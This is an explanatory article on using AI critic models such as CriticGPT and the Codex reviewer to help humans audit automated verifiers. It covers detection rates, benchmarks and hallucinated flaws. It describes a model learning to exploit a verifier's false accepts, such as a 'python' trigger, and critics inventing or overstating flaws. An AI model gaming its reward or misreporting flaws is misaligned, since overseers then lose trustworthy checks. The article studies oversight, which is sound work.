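# Model-written critiques in human audits: what they help people find and what they cost in independence

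## Why people audit automated verifiers

A verifier is an automated check that accepts or rejects the output of an AI model. Some verifiers are test suites that run a program the model wrote. Others compare a final answer with an answer key or use a second language model to grade the output. All of them make mistakes. False accepts, where the verifier passes a flawed output as correct, are usually the most troublesome because nothing afterwards marks the output as wrong. People therefore audit verifiers by checking already judged outputs by hand, either to find the verifier's errors or to estimate how common they are. This is slow and people miss things, so researchers have tried giving auditors a critic, a language model that points out suspected flaws.

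### What a false accept does in training

Verifiers grade benchmarks and also supply the reward in much of today's training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to one problem, the verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding problem, and the verifier accepts two correct programs and three flawed ones and rejects the other three. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so every accepted answer scores about +0.77 and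 every rejected one about −1.29. Training therefore reinforces each of the three flawed programs as strongly as each of the two correct ones.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated reward is enough to cause this, even if the model can't see the verifier's code.

It is harder to say how much damage these errors do. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it, so the error does not average out as random noise would. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small model on 250 Python tasks, one with the original tests as the reward (about three per task) and one with roughly a hundred extra tests per task. Close to half of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones had real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps the two versions differed by only 0.20 percentage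 points on tasks outside the training set. Gupta and Joshi describe a much worse case, an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". The model learned to use the trigger, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate of an error matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. A developer has to look at what the verifier accepts to know which of these cases applies.

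Verifiers' error rates vary widely. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined the verifiers that developers use on AI-written GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. By the study's own strict standard, 51.7% to 66.9% of the items these verifiers accepted were flawed. Estimates from human annotators, who worked blind on the main part of the collection, ranged from 44.2% to 51.6% of accepted items. Depending on the verifier, 44.8% to 86.9% of all flawed items in that part were accepted. By contrast, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports only three false accepts and six false rejects (correct outputs that the verifier turned away) in 1,200 cases.

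Part of the spread comes from differences in what counts as a flaw. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. Roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers. Some of those rejections concerned code quality, which the tests do not measure. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. Such inconsistency limits how far an audit can correct a verifier.

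### One function, read with and without help

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". Participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure version 12% of the time, those without one 29%. The assistant's code frequently just checked whether the path started with "/safedir". OpenAI later used the same task to demonstrate a critic, on an answer by ChatGPT that works essentially like this:

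```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

`abspath` turns the input into a full path and removes any ".." steps. The next line compares characters. Suppose the verifier is a test suite that contains only the first three paths in this table.

| Path given to the function | Path after `abspath` | Result | Right? |
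|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | unchanged | opens | yes |
| /etc/passwd | unchanged | refuses | yes |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | refuses | yes |
| /safedir_other/notes.txt | unchanged | opens | no |
| /safedir/link (a symbolic link to /etc/passwd) | unchanged | opens | no |

An ordinary false accept occurs when a faulty function passes all three of a verifier's tests and the verifier accepts it. Passing a limited set of checks shows only that none of the failures they test for turned up. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training method on this point.

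An auditor opens this item without help. The function looks tidy and the test report is clean. To catch the flaw, the auditor has to remember that `startswith` compares characters, not folders, and think of a path that no test contains, one to a sibling folder whose name begins with the same eight characters. To catch the symbolic link, the auditor also has to know that `abspath` does not follow links. An auditor could easily try "/etc/passwd", see the function refuse it and move on, but that only repeats a test the verifier has already run. The sibling folder is easy to overlook even for people who are thinking about security. The grading scheme that Perry and colleagues drew up for this task lists ".." and symbolic links as ways out of the directory, but not sibling folders.

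A critic takes the question and the answer as input and writes a critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings of critiques, mostly critiques of code in which people had planted bugs. In that paper, a critique generally consists of several comments, each tied to a quoted part of the answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reproduces the comment on the "/safedir" answer. The comment quotes the `startswith` line, calls the check insecure, lists symbolic links and similarly named directories as ways around it, and recommends `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method.

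With that comment, the auditor no longer has to search for the bug. Making a folder called "safedir_other" and calling the function takes a minute and shows whether the comment is right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue for critiques on the grounds that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. The auditor still has to judge the recommended fix, because pasting in `commonpath` alone would correct only one of the two flaws. `commonpath` also works on the text of the paths, so it blocks the sibling folder but leaves the symbolic link open unless the code resolves links first, for instance with `os.path.realpath`.

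Both flaws later appeared in working software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, describes one in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Older versions of the server could give access to unintended files when a path's prefix matched an allowed directory. The entry rates the severity as high (7.3 out of 10). OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) records the other flaw, which involves symbolic links, in the same server.

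### Finding errors and counting them

Some audits look for errors so that someone can fix them. For example, an auditor who thinks of the sibling folder can add a fourth test so that the verifier stops accepting that mistake. It makes sense for these audits to look where flaws are likely. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* took this approach with SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, five software engineers reviewed each of them, and the engineers marked 249 as broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the "/safedir" suite does. In a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, the figure was 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the audit found many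 tasks to repair but doesn't show how many flaws it missed.

The choice of sample can determine which kind of error an audit finds. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Sampling failures helps auditors find false rejects but makes false accepts harder to find.

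Other audits estimate how many errors the verifier makes, which requires sampling at random, either overall or within groups of known size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out the grouped version for measuring a model's accuracy. They group outputs by the model's stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by its share of all outputs. The same method suits a verifier's accepted outputs. Suppose a verifier has accepted 10,000 programs, 9,000 with high model confidence and 1,000 with low. Auditors read 100 from each group and find 2 flawed programs in the first and 30 in the second. The raw share is 32 out of 200, or 16%, but the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. A plain random sample of 200 would be expected to contain about ten flawed programs. Sampling the two groups equally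 finds about three times as many, but without weighting it also gives an error rate more than three times too high.

Weighting removes the bias, but an uneven sample can still make the estimate less precise. In simulated audits with 200 human labels, Choi and colleagues found a typical error of 4.56 percentage points when they sampled equally from every confidence group and 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. One round of auditing is not enough for a verifier that supplies a training reward. Gupta and Joshi advise developers to measure its errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, since the errors change as the model improves.

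Both purposes depend on the auditor recognising a flaw when they see it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates the chance that n random audits include at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. The paper's audits test whether researchers understand AI-written work, but the formula applies here too. At a failure rate of 5%, 45 audits give a 90% chance. An auditor who notices only half of the flaws needs 91 audits for the same chance of noticing one, and on average will report a failure rate of 2.5% instead of 5%. The main promise of a critic is to raise the auditor's recall, which is the share of real flaws they find. But a critic may help the auditor find more bugs to fix and still worsen the estimate of how many the verifier lets through.

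### Where the idea of a helper came from

The idea that AI should help people evaluate AI predates CriticGPT by several years. Saunders and colleagues trace it to three proposals from 2018. In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts and uses copies of a model to answer them. Saunders and colleagues say the underlying assumption is that people can evaluate the help more easily than the original work. Their own critic models commented on summaries of texts. McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code, arguing that training from human feedback is limited by people's ability to judge a model's output.

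Time is the more immediate limit. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per example. At that pace, reviewing the 10,000 accepted programs in the example above would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. Even the sample of 200 would take 167 hours.

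The amount of AI-written code to review is also growing. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. They also cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its models generate it, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A company in that position has a strong incentive to use a critic that spares its auditors the search for errors.

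But the company runs the audit because it does not fully trust an automated judgment, and a model's critique is another automated judgment. When a person audits a verifier with the critique in view, is the audit still a separate check, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss a flaw the verifier missed than one it caught? If the audit becomes less independent, do the extra flaws that people find make up for the loss?

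## How critic models are trained and how many more flaws people find with them

When Saunders and colleagues trained their critic models in 2022, they chose a task that almost anyone can check: summarising one aspect of a text. They collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles.

In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does everything himself. The last words reveal that he is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The question is where the story is set, and the answer given is a medieval kingdom. The model learned four main tasks on examples like this: answering the question, judging whether an answer contains a flaw (this one does), writing a critique (the answer should mention the video game), and refining the answer to address the critique (adding "in the video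 game Minecraft"). It also learned to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, so that it could rank its own critiques.

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to imitate human-written examples of each task, so that it could point out in a critique any mistake it could recognise when judging. They note that, because it learned by imitation, the model is unlikely to write anything that none of their labellers (the people paid to write and rate the examples) would have written.

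### Critiques of summaries

In the main experiment, labellers got a text of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary of it, and listed as many different flaws in the summary as they could find. Some worked unaided, while others could see up to eight model-written critiques, with those the model rated most helpful at the top, and could copy any of them into their list with a click. The assisted labellers listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write. Most of their entries came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

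The help also made labellers judge the model's summaries more harshly. Assisted labellers found fault with 78% of the summaries, compared with 54% for unaided labellers, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

But a longer list of complaints could mean that the model's critiques had led people to accept bad ones. To find out, Saunders and colleagues used seeded flaws, which are planted on purpose to measure detection. Labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded what was wrong with them. Other labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with critiques, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the other complaints, and considered 73% valid in unaided review and 71% in assisted review, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the ones people came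 up with alone.

This is good evidence that critiques can raise recall, but on a fairly easy task. Labellers needed at most ten minutes per item, and those who saw critiques still missed more than half of the seeded flaws. Most of the additional complaints were minor and about omissions from the summary. Labellers were also told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some of the gain may come from critiques that mentioned passages the unaided labellers never read.

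### Detecting a flaw and putting it into words

A critic can only help with flaws that it describes. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect flaws that the models' critiques failed to describe. In the test, a model writes two answers to a question, and one is selected by each of two methods. In the first method, the model rates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower rating wins. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique wins. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect more than it can explain.

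Scoring picked better answers than critiques did on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries stayed roughly constant as models grew, which Saunders and colleagues take as a sign that large models have relevant knowledge they do not articulate. They also suggest that, because some labellers write worse summaries than others, a model might recognise a careless labeller's style without detecting what is wrong with the summary.

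In later work on code, McAleese and colleagues trained models purely to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. They took the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, and found that their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Scores and critiques from similar models can evidently pick up different flaws. If a critic reports no flaw in an item, the model behind it may still be able to detect one, and a critique may find a flaw even when the suspicion score is low.

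### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues moved from imitation to reinforcement learning. CriticGPT started from a model in the GPT-4 family, and its training was similar to ChatGPT's. The process had four steps:

1. Contractors took answers by ChatGPT that contained Python code and edited subtle bugs into them. They described each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. They also had a critic to try the bug on, and their instructions were to make sure that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
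2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractor compared three of these with a fourth made from their own bug descriptions, and rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions. Does it point out the inserted bug? Does it miss any other severe problem? Does it contain a nitpick (a true comment too minor to matter) or a fake problem? How good is it overall?
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
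4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the critic so that it wrote critiques the reward model scored highly.

When the critic is in use, a search procedure can also generate many candidate critiques and keep one that scores well.

The inserted bugs make step 2 easier. Suppose a contractor puts the faulty `startswith` check into a correct version of the "/safedir" function. The first critique is that a folder called "/safedir_other" would get through. The second is that the function opens files only for reading. The third is a vague warning that path handling can be insecure. Because the contractor knows what the bug is, they can tell at once that only the first critique identifies it. With ordinary code, they would have to work out whether each claim is true, which can be hard if it concerns an obscure library. They would also have to search the program for severe bugs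 that none of the critiques mention, which is the task people need help with. Often there would be no severe bug, and the critic would learn little from the comparison.

Contractors agreed with one another more often on whether a critique contained the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When two contractors compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code without a reference bug, they often disagreed about which was better. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any code containing inserted bugs. Those critics did so much worse in automated tests, on both natural and inserted bugs, that the team did not run a human evaluation. They suspect that the inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model.

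The drawback is that the critic learns to look for the kinds of bugs that contractors like to insert. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, the version without the search procedure could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. When such a critic makes no comment, an auditor therefore has weaker evidence that the work is free of unusual flaws than that it is free of common ones.

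Later methods try to do without the human ratings. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training signal comes from running code, so the critic learns to write critiques that help a model repair its program. The paper argues that CriticGPT's reliance on human data limits how far the approach can scale. Training on test results has a drawback for someone auditing a test suite, because the critic gets no signal about bugs that those tests miss.

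Rewarding a critic for repairs can also fail to teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with a small model on grade-school maths problems, using three rewards based on how a second model revised its answer after reading the critique. None of the rewards taught the critic to make this distinction effectively. Some critics became too conservative and encouraged the second model to leave its answers alone. Others became aggressive, which fixed more wrong answers but also risked spoiling correct ones. An auditor would notice this weakness more than a developer would, because the auditor first has to determine whether the answer is wrong.

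### What people found with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of faulty code. One had inserted bugs that they had held back from training. The other had natural mistakes by ChatGPT that a contractor had already caught during ordinary rating work. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to spot, as expected given how the team found them. Audits are meant to find false accepts, which are natural errors that got through a check, and neither set is a sample of those.

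Contractors then wrote reviews, either alone or starting from the critic's text. These reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on an example, could run the code and look things up in manuals, and they declined only 4% of the tasks. Other contractors rated the results four at a time, without knowing whether a person, a model or both had written them. These are the preferences on the natural bugs:

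| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone against a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT as a critic | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The 69% intervals make the figures look more precise than they are. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67% for the first row and 56% to 65% for the second. CriticGPT and the assisted reviewers both clearly beat people working alone, but these figures are not evidence that either beat the other.

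Preference is also a loose measure of detection, because raters considered how concise a critique was and whether it contained nitpicks. The inserted bugs measure detection more directly, since raters knew what each bug was and could check whether a critique mentioned it. Both CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. If anything, the rule that a critic had to miss the bug in one of three attempts made this test harder for the models.

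McAleese and colleagues examined the human reviews to see why they fell short. The main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. The second was gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some of the bugs. The researchers add that one could surely find people who would outperform the models. The contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's answers at the time, so other auditors may gain more or less from a critic.

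People with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. People mostly helped by filtering, as the teams reported fewer hallucinated flaws (problems that do not exist) and fewer nitpicks than the critic did by itself. On this evidence, an assisted reviewer's recall is largely the critic's. The critic helps if it finds flaws the reviewer would have missed, but the assisted reviewer may do little to catch flaws the critic misses.

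### Choosing the correct program

The experiments so far measured whether a critique mentioned a flaw. But an audit has to end with a verdict, and McAleese and colleagues report in an appendix that they also tried to measure whether critiques help people reach the right one. They took hard, competition-style programming problems with test suites that show which solutions work, and for each problem they paired a solution that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution, and some had a model-written critique of each.

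The critiques did not help significantly, and the small improvement in the results could easily be chance. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed to spot the bugs because of an imbalance in effort. ChatGPT rarely solved problems this hard, so they had to sample many attempts to find suitable pairs, while the critic got only one try at spotting the bugs.

The test was also hard on the contractors, who could not run the code and had less than half the time that reviewers typically took in the main study. The critic was an early version without the search procedure. A current critic model that can run programs might well do better, so the result doesn't rule out that critiques can improve verdicts. But this is the only experiment in the paper that scores people's choices against a known right answer, and its result was negative. The imbalance in effort is also realistic, since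 a model in training may make thousands of attempts at problems like these, and the flawed ones that reach an auditor are those that were not caught earlier.

### Reviewers that run the code

CriticGPT was given a question and a single, typically short block of code. Real software has many files, and whether a change is correct often depends on code elsewhere. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes CriticGPT's successor at OpenAI, a reviewer that is part of the coding model Codex. The article calls CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, unsuitable for deployment in practice.

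The new reviewer can open any file in the repository (all of a project's code) and run programs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, it follows the dependencies between parts of the code and runs tests to check whether a change works. For the "/safedir" function, such a reviewer could try to open a file in the sibling folder and report that it opened. The auditor would then have a demonstration instead of just a claim. In OpenAI's tests, a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

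Trębacz and colleagues put precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, ahead of recall. They argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, however much it catches. A comment is worth making if this quantity is above zero:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If S is the time a correct comment saves, V the time it takes to check and F the time lost to a false alarm, a comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes in distraction. If the bug would take a developer 30 minutes to deal with later, the reviewer should comment only when it is at least 57% likely to be right. If the bug would take two hours, 16% is enough. An auditor looking for false accepts in a training reward is usually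 closer to the second case, because one missed flaw can affect many training steps. A reviewer tuned for busy developers will therefore leave out some comments that the auditor should check. Developers can instruct the Codex reviewer to share as many findings as possible.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. The share of flaws it finds in them is harder to determine. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall using problems that an earlier reviewer had pointed out and people had confirmed. Even with a small computing budget, the newer reviewer found a large share of the severe problems. But the test could not include bugs that the earlier reviewer had missed.

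The comments themselves are also hard to judge. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. Several times she had thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, and found only after an hour of digging that Codex was right. Checking a critique can take longer than it did in the "/safedir" example.

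### How many known bugs current reviewers find

The most informative recent figures come from a benchmark published in October 2026. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer received that pull request and a copy of the project as it stood at the time, with no hint that anything was wrong, and listed its findings, most severe first. Three language models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with human ones.

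Human reviewers had noticed half of the bugs before the change was merged into the project, and the rest came to light only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, listed 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second among its top five findings, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes. The second figure matters more here because those bugs had already got past the project's own checks, which makes them the nearest thing in this literature to false accepts.

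Averaged over both groups, the best reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Much of this improvement comes from the newer reviewer making more comments, about six per pull request compared with about two. If only the top comment counts, the averages are roughly 36% for the older reviewer and 42% for the newer one. The benchmark does not score comments that don't match the known bug, so we can't tell from it how many of the extra comments were worth reading.

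Yang and colleagues also estimate that humans and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The study defined its two groups of bugs so that humans had caught all of the first and none of the second, which makes the combined figure the average of 100% and 64.2%. Nobody in the study read the AI's comments and decided what to do about them. An assisted reviewer would reach 82.1% only by recognising every correct finding as correct, and the experience Trębacz describes suggests that people won't always do so.

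The reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further bugs from two large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or a test run. Across six leading models on the open-source tasks, the reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both gave its intended behavior, and none checked whether the code matched. Running the code might have shown the problem, but the reviewers did that in only 8% of their steps.

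*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures what share of the issues raised by human reviewers an AI reviewer also raises. Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent raised about 40%. Human comments are an imperfect standard because, as Yang and colleagues point out, some are nitpicks, and people overlook real bugs that an AI might report. A low score can therefore mean that an AI reviewer misses flaws or that it notices different ones.

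### Comments that people act on

Companies that run these reviewers every day rarely know how many bugs there were to find. Most figures from real use instead describe how people respond to the comments, which companies can observe. Anthropic's reviewer sends several AI agents to look for bugs in parallel, then tries to filter out false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. That increase doesn't measure how many of the comments were correct.

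Two academic studies followed what happened to AI comments in open-source projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations, some started by people and others by AI. The results depend heavily on what counts as a success:

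| Source | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code in response to the comment | 52.7% of Codex's comments inside OpenAI |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopts the suggested code | 16.6% of AI suggestions, 56.5% of human ones |
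| Anthropic | Engineers do not mark the finding as incorrect | More than 99% of findings |

These rates don't measure how many comments describe a real flaw. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, or fix the bug and forget to mark it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. The developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them, and the problem was an incorrect comment in only 67. More often, the developer explained that the code was intentional. Anthropic's figure has a similar problem, because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect.

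The type of comment matters too. Copilot has the highest rate in the study by Cynthia and colleagues, but only 18.1% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, meaning code that does the wrong thing or lacks something it needs. Many of the others suggested a different approach or better documentation. For Codex, which has the lowest rate, the share was 88.6%. An auditor looking for false accepts would probably prefer Codex's mix, despite the lower rate.

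Even if people were right to act on every comment, that rate wouldn't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, measured both the usefulness of comments and the share of known bugs they identified, using 174 pull requests that each contained a known bug. Language models classified each comment as hitting the bug, making some other valid point or being noise. They rated 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, as useful, but those comments identified only 8.1% of the known bugs, so a team that looked only at usefulness would have thought it a good reviewer. The standard for usefulness was lenient, because the models were instructed to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful.

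The best systems in that benchmark found about a third of the bugs, well below the 71.9% that Yang and colleagues report. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks used different collections of bugs and different kinds of systems. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose workings are not public, the systems tested by Pereira and colleagues used older or smaller models and could not run code or use other tools. Neither benchmark shows how much a critic would help a particular company's auditors. To find out, the company would have to plant flaws in its own outputs, or collect old ones as Yang and colleagues did, and count how many its auditors find with and without the critic.

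## Hallucinated flaws and what they cost

A company that counts the flaws its auditors find with a critic should also count the critic's comments that waste their time. Critics report problems that do not exist and describe real problems in misleading ways. Auditors can refute some of these claims just by running the code, but others take an afternoon to check.

### The kinds of wrong comment

The comment on `startswith` was only part of CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" answer, which McAleese and colleagues print in full in their appendix. CriticGPT also wrote that the function could create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions" because it opens files only for reading. The task never mentions writing, and read-only access is the safer choice. A third comment was that printing error messages could expose sensitive details. The function does print them, but nothing in the task suggests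 that an attacker would see the output. The critique ends with "these issues must be addressed", as if they were all equally serious. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the issues other than the path check.

Another sample comes from a participant in the study by Perry and colleagues, who wrote one function to encrypt a string and another to decrypt it. The program uses a cipher mode that produces a tag, a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering, but it throws the tag away. CriticGPT correctly pointed this out. It also objected that the program imports its encryption library under the name `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" name `Cryptodome`, which risks a clash with an outdated, insecure library.

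McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment on this program is a hallucinated flaw, but they don't say which. The import comment is the more likely one. The pycryptodome package installs as `Crypto` on purpose, and a sister package uses the name `Cryptodome`. The comment is partly true, since the old and new libraries do interfere if someone installs both. An auditor who doesn't know how the packages differ would have little reason to trust the comment about the tag more than the import comment.

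The first three examples below come from CriticGPT's sample critiques. The fourth is invented and applies to a repaired version of the "/safedir" function that resolves symbolic links.

| Kind of comment | Example | What the auditor has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated flaw | The library prefers the name `Cryptodome` | Is the claim true? |
| Nitpick | The encryption function has no error handling for messages that aren't strings (the task specifies a string) | Does it matter to the verdict? |
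| Overstated real flaw | Printing an error message is a security risk | How serious is it? |
| True claim that the auditor can't verify | An attacker could swap a file for a link in the instant between the check and the opening | Can anyone demonstrate it in the time available? |

In practice, an auditor often can't tell a hallucinated flaw from a true claim that is hard to verify. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, looked at 20 programs that had passed every test but that an AI auditor had still flagged. Where the AI's comments implied that certain inputs would cause trouble, Dong ran the program on them and compared the results with those of a reference solution. Two programs differed from the reference, so the AI auditor may have noticed something the tests had missed. Nine agreed with the reference on every input. The comments on the other nine yielded no valid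 input to try, so this method could neither confirm nor refute them.

### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

Each additional comment in a critique could identify the real flaw, but it could also be wrong. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and that models that invented more flaws also caught more real ones.

Later comments tend to be less useful than the first few. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, for bugs discovered only after the change was merged, the best reviewer's top comment identified the known bug 36.2% of the time. The second and third comments together added 19.2 percentage points, the fourth and fifth 8.8, and the next five 4.4. Some of the later comments may describe other real bugs, though.

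Dong's main experiment measured how many flawed programs an AI auditor caught and how many correct ones it wrongly flagged. A model wrote Python functions for standard programming problems. Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed a larger hidden set, and 150 that passed both. An AI auditor from a different company then read each program and decided whether to block it. The auditor caught 10.7% of the flawed programs in a single reading. When Dong took eight readings and counted a program as flagged if any of them blocked it, the auditor caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings pooled from three models caught 48.2% of the flawed programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

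Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. Dong added one sentence asking the auditor to look for what the visible tests do not cover. In a subset of 56 flawed programs, the auditor then flagged 25 in a single reading, up from 10. Flags on correct programs also rose by 12.5 percentage points, although that increase could be due to chance. A recall figure therefore means little without the share of sound work that the critic flagged.

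### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT's search procedure, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off. Since each comment follows a quoted passage, the procedure can make the critic continue by opening a new quotation on its behalf:

1. Open a quotation and have the critic continue from there in four different ways.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model (the one that predicts contractors' ratings) and keep the best two.
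3. Open another quotation at the end of each of the two and sample four continuations of each. Score these eight longer critiques and again keep the best two.
4. Repeat step 3 until there have been four rounds in all.
5. From all the critiques generated along the way, choose the one with the highest value of: reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

The first round produces four candidates and each of the other three produces eight, so there are 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 to choose from.

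The bonus determines how long the final critique is. Suppose the best critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0, and the best with four comments scores 0.7 because one of its comments is doubtful. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five comments per critique, and used the four-comment setting for most of their results. A developer can change the setting without retraining the critic.

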